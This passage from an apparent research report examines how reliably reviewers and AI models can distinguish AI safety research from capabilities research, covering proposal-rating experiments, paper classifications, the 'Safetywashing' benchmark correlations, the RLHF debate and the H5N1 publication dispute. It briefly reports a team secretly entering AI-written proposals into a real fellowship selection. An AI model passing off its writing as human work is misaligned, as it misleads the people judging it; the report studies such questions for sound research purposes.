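| Uncertainty about how well a proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading would fix the misreadings, about a sixth of the total, and perhaps a few of the cases of confusing text. A literature search would help raters who don't know the earlier work. Clearer instructions might settle how much the question matters, although raters already had instructions to focus on the proposal itself. Together, these causes make up 37 per cent.

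Rereading the proposals would not resolve the two largest causes of disagreement, which together account for 44 per cent. In one discussion, a rater liked a proposal because it was a simple first step that somebody ought to take. The other rater cited earlier research, thought the proposal unoriginal and preferred a different one. Both understood the proposals, and their rankings hardly changed after they explained their reasons. A fund could reduce this sort of disagreement by deciding how much novelty should count, since that depends on what the fund wants. It can't settle differences in empirical expectations this way. If one reviewer expects a method to work on future systems and another doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, and they may not find out for years.

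These percentages are rough, because the AI model had to choose one main cause for each disagreement and 19 per cent fitted none of the categories. But the scores give some support to the idea that misreading isn't the main problem. The two pairs didn't move closer together after discussion. If misreading had caused most of the disagreement, they should have, because discussion is a good way to discover that someone has misread a proposal.

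### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection to the experiment is that the raters had too little time. For each group of five questions, or 15 proposals, they spent 90 minutes working alone and then 60 minutes in discussion, which is six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had about as much time, and they did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two AI ideas.

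Baig and colleagues accept part of this. In a separate exercise, raters compared the AI system's proposals with proposals written by humans and by Opus 4.6 without the system's elaborate method for generating them. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters agreed with each other only about half the time. The team concluded that the raters would have needed more time and a discussion stage to give useful answers.

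In December 2025 the team had also entered two proposals from an earlier AI system in the fellowship's real selection process without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team thinks this partly demonstrates that models can write good proposals and partly reflects the limits of quick human review, but two proposals are too few to show which matters more.

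More time would probably reduce misreading and let raters look up earlier work. It's less clear whether it would change their expectations about which techniques will generalise. Real panels may not have much more time for a short application, so the experiment could be a fair imitation of the first round of selection, even if it understates what the same researchers could do with a full day.

### AI models on the same pairs

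The team gave 19 AI models the raters' instructions and asked them which proposal in each pair the rater had preferred. Fable 5 was right most often, at 60 per cent, followed by Kimi K3 at 59 and Grok 4.5 at 58. Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals, scored 45 per cent, and the lowest score was 41.

A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 is barely above chance. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would do as well. The result may still be more than luck, because Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent as the team let it reason for longer, and it improved in much the same way when it scored proposals one at a time.

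The models did poorly partly because of the set-up. With the questions shown, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals from different questions but only 31 per cent on the 18 pairs from the same question, apparently because it preferred whichever proposal answered the question more directly. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

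The comparison somewhat favours people over the models, because the human figure of 77 per cent comes from researchers who had already discussed the proposals with a partner, and the models had no such discussion. But the models' low scores suggest that a fund shouldn't yet expect a model to replace its reviewers on this kind of question, or to break ties between them.

The team also had five models compare the proposals in each pair on single qualities. The models' judgments of which proposal was more novel correlated with the raters' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, while their judgments of which project's results would matter more for making advanced AI safer correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23. The second set of correlations may be low because the models are bad at judging importance, but it's also possible that safety researchers choosing between safety proposals mostly pick the more original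 one.

### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found much better agreement by asking a narrower question. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, they collected short texts that defend a position on topics where nobody can look up the right answer, including AI safety, ethics and decision theory, together with 951 critiques of those texts. They reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether a particular argument against it is good. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct, and then gave it an overall score.

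Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and others rated some of them. Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, and their overall scores, each a weighted mix of separate scores, differed by 0.139 on average. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159. GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, differed by about 0.21.

Four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Individual raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the meetings and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Only three large disagreements remained. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

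This looks far better than the results from *TASTE*, but the extra time explains only part of it. Each critique got about nine minutes of discussion (seven or eight hours for 52 critiques), roughly twice as long as each proposal got. The critiques also varied much more in quality, which makes agreement easier. Many were plainly bad, especially those by AI models, while the long ones that the team wrote itself were almost always strong, and raters could often tell which were which. Cooper and colleagues found that raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 in the middle of the scale without being able to say why.

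No second group discussed the same critiques, either. The raters differed less after the meetings, which shows that they convinced each other, but the proposal experiment gives reason not to assume that another group would have reached the same view. Most of the raters had also designed the scoring, so they probably shared an understanding of it that outside reviewers would lack.

The causes of disagreement also differed. Most large disagreements began with different readings of the position or the critique, or different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute something. These are easier to fix than different expectations about future AI. A safety panel could borrow the approach by asking reviewers to write down specifically how a project might advance capabilities, then having the other reviewers rate that argument. They might agree that a proposed training method would work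 equally well for making a model more capable, even if they disagree about funding the project. Nobody seems to have tried this on grant proposals.

### Ratings of whole research areas

In *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues had 53 specialists rate research areas from a list of 105, rather than individual proposals, for importance and tractability. Such ratings could help a fund decide which topics to invite, and they separate importance from tractability, two of the qualities that raters of proposals weighted differently.

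Ratings of research areas are less useful for judging individual applications. The three proposals for each question in *TASTE* mostly belonged to the same area, so raters who agreed completely about areas would still have had to choose between the proposals. An area can also contain both safety and capabilities research. Importance and tractability both concern what research could do for safety, so a high rating on both doesn't show how the research would affect capabilities.

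### The missing experiment

None of this work tests whether AI safety researchers can tell safety research from capabilities research. The raters in *TASTE* stated preferences between proposals that were all meant as safety research, in areas such as controlling untrustworthy models and overseeing models more capable than people. Their instructions mentioned novelty, approach and the project's likely value, but did not include judging its effect on capabilities. A rater could agree with every label in the benchmark and still be unable to spot a capabilities project described in the language of safety.

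There appears to be no published experiment that tests how accurately safety researchers can sort a mixture of safety and capabilities proposals. The low agreement among reviewers in *TASTE* doesn't settle how well they would do. Sorting by topic could avoid the two largest causes of disagreement in *TASTE*, but forecasting effects on capabilities would give reviewers more empirical predictions to disagree about.

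Testing whether reviewers can sort proposals by topic would be fairly cheap. A funder could take proposals from safety programmes and ordinary machine-learning programmes, give reviewers a definition of safety research, and see how often they identify which kind of programme each proposal came from. The funder would need to have the proposals rewritten in one style, or reviewers might recognise the source from the writing, as Cooper and colleagues' raters often could. The test would also need borderline cases, such as capabilities projects whose applicants had tried to make them sound like safety research, because a fund most needs its panel to catch those. The source of a borderline proposal doesn't reliably show whether it is safety research, so somebody would have to decide how to classify each one before measuring how often reviewers get it right.

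## Classifications of published AI research and tests of safety benchmarks

People who count safety papers have to sort research as a funder's panel does, but for thousands of papers. They have the advantage of published results, which aren't available when a panel reviews a proposal. But most of them relied mainly on titles and abstracts, which is less than a panel's reviewers get to read, and they ran into the same borderline cases.

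### Written rules and who applied them

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory tracks AI publications by subject. Its definition of AI safety covers research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions", with few harmful side effects in real use. The definition is deliberately broad and includes robustness, explainability, bias and even the training of people who use AI systems.

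The link to safety must be direct, so a generally more accurate training method doesn't count, even though accuracy can make a system more robust. Papers that stress benchmark gains as evidence of their value are less likely to qualify, and annotators leave out any paper whose argument or subject is unclear. A safety panel could also treat an emphasis on benchmark gains as a sign of capabilities research, since panelists would need only the paper's text to check for it, but this would count against some real safety work. For example, researchers who invent a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) also need a benchmark to show that it works.

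ETO's staff labelled papers using drafts of the definition and revised it over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for guessing whether a paper is about safety. It kept the rules that were correct, by the staff's labels, for at least 74 per cent of the papers they flagged. The team used these rules to label a much larger set of papers and trained a classifier on those labels. The 74 per cent is a minimum for each rule, so it doesn't show how accurate the finished classifier is. ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* warns that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a particular article is AI safety research.

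A 2026 project gave the whole job to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model had to put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covered only misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, so it was narrower than ETO's definition. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2 per cent) in it:

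| Year | Share labelled safety | Papers labelled safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The team published the model's reasoning for every paper, but did not estimate how often the labels were wrong. Even if all nine papers labelled safety in 2019 were mistakes, the model wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of that year's papers. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers labelled safety in 2026 would be mistakes, so most of the increase would be real. But the error rate could have risen, because recent conferences include far more papers about chatbots and their failures, and many of these are borderline cases. Researchers may also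 have started to describe similar work in safety terms, and the model could hardly detect this because it read only abstracts.

The team also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because language models did the task poorly and even people's judgements could be contradictory. It gave no figures for either problem, but both fit the distinction between sorting papers by topic and forecasting their effects.

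For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They read titles and abstracts, turned to the full text when unsure, and found 80 such papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 categories, using a language model as a check.

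Delaney and colleagues' largest category, with 31 papers, was research on improving human feedback, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. They counted it all as safety research, while noting that the boundary with capabilities research isn't clear. A funder who agreed with them about the papers' contents but classed this work as capabilities research would count 39 per cent fewer safety papers.

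In *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an online discussion of a study by the think tank IAPS, a reader did a rough check of the study's dataset and found that it missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability and gave two other papers the wrong label. One of the researchers replied that the two labels came from GPT-4o and that the team had already corrected them. The search missed the other papers because they had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. An earlier version of the dataset had also left out relevant papers because of a coding error. The known errors were therefore mostly in finding papers, which a funder doesn't need to do because applicants send in their own proposals.

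In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a wider definition that included policy research, studies of AI products already in use, and anything that makes models more reliable. With the help of OpenAI's o3-mini, they labelled 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI (12 per cent) as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies and six universities, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.2 per cent for conferences, but the wider definition is probably one reason it is so much higher.

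For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke gave a Gemini model only the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had it estimate the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Readers objected that the search missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, and that companies seldom publish the work that improves their best models. If the second objection is right, even perfect labels would understate how much of these companies' research is about capabilities.

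### One paper under several definitions

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary, unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. NSF's exclusion of research on security against adversaries wouldn't obviously apply, because nobody altered the photographs to fool a classifier. The paper would probably count as safety research under ETO's definition, which includes robustness to unfamiliar inputs. It would also fit Delaney and colleagues' robustness category if one of the three companies they covered had published it.

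ImageNet-A might not qualify for the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. One of the database's compilers called Hendrycks's papers very borderline and would now leave them out, since such work would exist even if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. The comment wasn't about ImageNet-A, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Asking whether work would exist without that motive has some appeal for funders, because work that would happen anyway has less need of their money. However, reviewers would have to guess what researchers would do if their motives were different.

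Another way to judge the paper is by which models do well on its test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of images. At least among the models tested, the supposed safety benchmark ranked models almost exactly as an ordinary capability test did. Hendrycks and Basart worked on both papers, so they were partly judging their own earlier work.

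### How to measure the overlap with capabilities

The term "safetywashing" refers to presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks make this easy, Ren and colleagues tested whether models that are more capable in general also get better safety scores. For language models, they worked in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
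2. They combined the 12 scores into one by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most.
3. They tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model.
4. They calculated the correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

If *z*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, the model's capability score is

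*G*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ.

The weights *w*ⱼ maximize the variance of *G*, with the sum of their squares fixed at 1. The single score *G* accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results on the 12 benchmarks.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, it equals

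*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The results for the chat models varied widely:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
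| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found by an algorithm | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

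The 12 capability benchmarks had correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the combined capability score, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capabilities. They found similar patterns when they replaced the capability score with an estimate of the computing power used to train each model.

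"Safetywashing" counts any correlation with capabilities below 0.40 as low, including negative ones. This suits the paper's purpose, because building a stronger model isn't enough to raise a WMDP score. But WMDP's correlation of −0.88 means that scores strongly tend to fall as models become more capable. A weak model scores well because it knows little about biology, so a good score alone doesn't show that anyone has done safety work.

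The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark measures safety or capability, as Ren and colleagues show for calibration. Suppose a model states a confidence *c* in its answers, and a share *p* of the answers given with that confidence are right. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is the average of

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.24, while one that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better, lower score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the first term. A reviewer who knew this could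 ask which measure a proposal on calibration would use.

### Whether reviewers could guess the result

Ren and colleagues write that it is "difficult to predict ahead of time" which benchmarks are independent of capabilities. They argue that people can make plausible cases for and against almost any area of safety research, and that these cases don't match the data. If benchmarks are this hard to predict, a panel that judges from descriptions alone will often be wrong. Similar benchmarks can give opposite results. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a correlation with capabilities of −0.37 when its questions are ambiguous and 0.77 when extra context settles the answer. ANLI and GCG both test robustness to adversaries, but their correlations are 0.82 and −0.28.

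This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Ren and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make predictions. Some results do seem easy to predict. For example, they skipped the arguments about dangerous knowledge because they thought a negative correlation was obvious. Their results also suggest that scores on tests of whether a model knows the right answer tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave often don't. They discuss this rule of thumb for ethics and warn against relying on such rules without measurement, but they don't test how often it would be right.

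A funder could run that test cheaply by showing reviewers descriptions of safety benchmarks, asking them to guess each correlation, and comparing the guesses with the measured values. If the reviewers guessed badly, that would be a good reason to doubt that they can forecast a project's effects, though guessing well wouldn't prove that they can.

### From models to projects

Even a perfectly measured correlation between safety and capability scores only describes differences between existing models, whereas a funder wants to know what a project would change. Suppose a model's safety score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one due to its general capability and one due to its safety training. If the standard deviation across models is 2 for the first part and 1 for the second, the correlation between safety and capability is 2/√5, or about 0.89. A project could still improve the safety training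 without making the model more capable. That gain would be real safety progress, even though the high correlation makes the benchmark look like a capability test.

Researchers can separate a method's effect on a benchmark score from the effect of using a stronger model by applying the method to one model and comparing its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score can be useful in this way, but object that the practice tends to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, because developers then report higher scores from stronger models as safety progress. This is a good argument against using the benchmark in advertising, but a weaker one against funding a project that keeps the model fixed.

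A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is valuable, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation of about zero. A property can also be important even if its correlation is high. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should often leave such properties alone because they will improve anyway as models get larger. This argument assumes that the pattern will continue and that the improvement will come before the problem does serious harm.

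The data also don't justify a cut-off as precise as 0.40. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7, and the uncertainty is even greater because many of the models are closely related. The correlations of around 0.8 are clearly high, but the true correlation for a benchmark such as AdvGLUE++, measured at 0.46, could be above or below the cut-off.

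The correlation also depends on how answers are scored. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.81 when models chose from a list of answers, but 0.33 when they wrote their own and a judge scored those answers for truthfulness. This is partly because a model can be truthful by saying "I have no comment". When the judge also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73.

### Results from newer models

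All the language models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable results. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

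Safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated weakly with each other. Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. This supports Ren and colleagues' main finding, and Desai and colleagues found similar results for models released before and after October 2024.

They also confirmed the problem with BBQ. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other test of bias for their recent commercial releases.

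But the study also found that the correlation between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used an AI model as a judge than by whether they were meant to measure the same thing. This is a reason for caution about the original method, because most of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks have fixed correct answers, and a safety benchmark with fixed answers might correlate with them partly because of its format. Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may not be a fault, since a concept such as bias can have several unrelated parts.

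Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. In R-Judge, one of the safety benchmarks, models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Models' scores on MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, had a correlation of 0.71 with their average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with their specificity, the share of safe records that they recognised as safe.

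The choice of models mattered just as much. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 with the first nine models but 0.16 with 20. R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18. Ren and colleagues used more models than this, but a funder should be wary of any claim about a new benchmark that rests on only a few models.

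Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies could differ considerably in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. Something other than general knowledge must account for this, perhaps the companies' safety training, though the researchers stress that their results don't show causes.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision with sensitivity and gives no direct credit for correct rejections. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Using F1 to measure a panel's accuracy can likewise favor reviewers who accept everything. On the ten invented proposals at the start of this report, such a reviewer would score 0.57, while Reviewer 2, who rejected three of the six unsuitable ones, would score 0.44.

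### Using the measurements when a proposal has no results

A panel can't calculate these correlations for a proposal, because nobody has done the work yet, but it can check the benchmarks that the applicants plan to use. If a project promises to make models more truthful and will measure this only with multiple-choice TruthfulQA, reviewers have a specific reason to ask how the team will distinguish a safety improvement from a general one. A good answer would be to test the same model before and after the intervention, on the safety benchmark and several capability benchmarks. If the safety benchmark is unfamiliar, the team could run it on some of the models that Desai and colleagues tested and compare the results with the data they published.

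Applicants who already have pilot results could include them with the proposal. For other applicants, the measurements would come too late for the funding decision, but the funder could use them to check the panel's forecasts and to decide whether to renew a grant. The measurements would cover only the effect on the models tested, and a method that leaves those models no more capable might still give other researchers an idea for building stronger ones.

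Much safety research has no suitable benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and several other areas for this reason. Interpretability, which overlaps heavily with transparency, was the largest subject in the 2026 classification of conference papers, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Theoretical work is even harder to score. A fund that required benchmark results would therefore exclude much of the research that the labelling projects count as safety.

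If a fund favoured benchmarks that correlate weakly with general capabilities, applicants could add one to almost any machine-learning project. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the proposed method was relevant to the benchmark. Ren and colleagues list grant applications and the reputation of safety teams among the sources of safetywashing, but they don't estimate how common it is.

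## Later audits and disputes in AI, biology and climate aid

Labels are sometimes easier to judge years later, once others have used the research or examined the records. Hindsight has helped only a little with a training method that OpenAI researchers developed as safety work, and with two bird flu papers that a US advisory board at first wanted to censor. It has helped much more with thousands of aid projects that governments had tagged as climate work.

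### A safety method that improved chatbots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to choose the highly rated ones. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, because people can't always judge consequences and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm. The remedies that interested him also depend on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers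 he talked to thought training on such judgements was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to get people working on the remedies. A panel that sorted proposals by aim would probably have called his work safety research.

RLHF also made language models better products. Without it, a language model continues the text it is given, so users have to write a prompt that makes the answer they want a likely continuation. A model tuned on people's ratings usually responds to a prompt as an instruction. OpenAI had applied RLHF to language models by 2019, later used it in commercial models, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Christiano's post appeared two months later, and much of the discussion in the comments is about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

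### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano argues that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution. RLHF let them study real failures instead of arguing about hypothetical ones, and it supplied components for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

He accepts that RLHF made AI more useful, but thinks it sped up progress very little, because simpler methods worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF as models improved. In a footnote, he makes a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He also expects that holding RLHF back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, which would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay.

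The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. The critic pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by then, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use chatbot at a time when the public underestimated language models. He argued that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

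The two came closer when they realised that they had been defining AI investment differently. The critic was thinking of a yearly total of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept that figure. They still disagreed about its consequences, and about what would have happened without RLHF:

| Question | Christiano | Main critic | What could settle it |
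|---|---|---|---|
| Would training on good example conversations have worked about as well? | Yes | No, developers would have had less control | An experiment |
| Would others have developed RLHF soon anyway? | Very likely | Doubtful | Nothing, though rivals' plans from the time would help |
| How much sooner will advanced AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks | Nothing, though investment records could narrow the range |

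Only the question about example conversations is purely factual, and the evidence on it in the discussion is inconclusive. Commenters compared OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, with text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate the outputs that people rated highest. Some users noticed little difference and others a large one. Both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show what human feedback as a whole contributed. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models. A cleaner test would apply both methods to the same starting model and let people use the results without knowing which was which.

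The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved badly and which one outsider guessed had not been trained with RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly.

No experiment can show who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. If so, safety researchers' opinion of the method affected how soon it arrived.

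Christiano also objected that if every cause of AI investment got as much credit as the critic gave ChatGPT, the credit would add up to far more than the total. He later withdrew part of this objection. The variances of independent causes add, but the sizes of their effects don't. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000, and a hundred independent causes with effects of $10 billion each would account for all of that variance, since 100 × 10² is also 10,000. Another commenter gave the example of two founders who would each have failed without the other. Each founder's effect equals the company's whole value, so the two effects add up to twice that value. A funder can overcount in the same way if it compares the outcome with and without each grant, then adds up the differences.

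Other critics doubt the safety benefits themselves, arguing that RLHF hides a model's problems instead of fixing them, or that the approach will fail with systems much more capable than people. Only experience with stronger systems can show whether the second argument is true. Christiano agrees that it would be powerful if true, because most of the benefits he claims would then not be real.

Christiano found the objection about timing most compelling. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. Christiano knew the project well and still badly misjudged when it would become useful, so an outside panel in 2017 would probably have done no better.

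Christiano doesn't think work on RLHF should automatically count as alignment research. He wants each project to include an argument that it addresses an important failure. A panel could ask applicants for such an argument without having to predict whether their research would lead to another product like ChatGPT.

### Two votes on the bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both groups had studied whether the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals.

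In December the board advised the journals to publish the papers only without the details that others would need to repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board thought the potential harm from full publication exceeded the benefits, as Berns and Casadevall (2012) explained on its behalf in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*. Its advice was not binding because it had no legal authority over the journals (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

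The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm soon. They had heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials track the virus, and they feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would immediately help anyone who wanted to misuse it, and that the benefits for tracking were uncertain and probably distant.

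The reversal isn't a clean test of the board's reliability, because the authors had revised their papers and supplied more data before it. The 12–6 split is more informative, because all eighteen advisers read the same paper and heard the same briefings, yet they disagreed about a question of fact, whether the virus it described was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air.

Another reason for the change had little to do with the danger, so a member could have changed their vote without changing their mind about the risk. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that censoring the papers proved unworkable. There was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. A group of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries had also called for full publication after a World Health Organization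 meeting in February.

Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that US officials had designed the March meeting to produce this result. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his leaked letter. He wrote that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He added that nobody working on the front line of H5N1 control had spoken at the meeting, and he called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted no, thought he made very valid points.

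NIH, whose staff had planned the meeting, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official said Osterholm had misunderstood some facts and hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News. Whoever was right, grant panels that rely on experts with a stake face the same problem.

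Ten years without misuse would be only weak evidence about which side of the board was right. Suppose one member thought there was a 5 per cent chance that someone would misuse the paper in that time, and another thought the chance was 0.1 per cent. They would then put the chance of no misuse at 95 per cent and 99.9 per cent respectively. If no misuse occurred, a neutral observer should shift the odds towards the second member by a factor of only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05.

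### How far biosecurity reviewers agree

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) measured agreement between reviewers more directly. A team from Stanford University and the iGEM Foundation, which runs a student competition in synthetic biology, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to judge four real student projects, using questions adapted from US government guidance. Between 8 and 11 experts judged each project, and on two projects their risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did.

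The team also listed eight ways to manage a project's risks, from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts who had read the same project agreed on about 60 per cent of these measures, slightly more than expected by chance. Experts recommended 2.43 of the eight measures on average, or 30 per cent, and two people picking measures at random at that rate would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.30² + 0.70²). The kappa is therefore about 0.05, well below the 0.34 for accepting or rejecting papers at NeurIPS in 2021.

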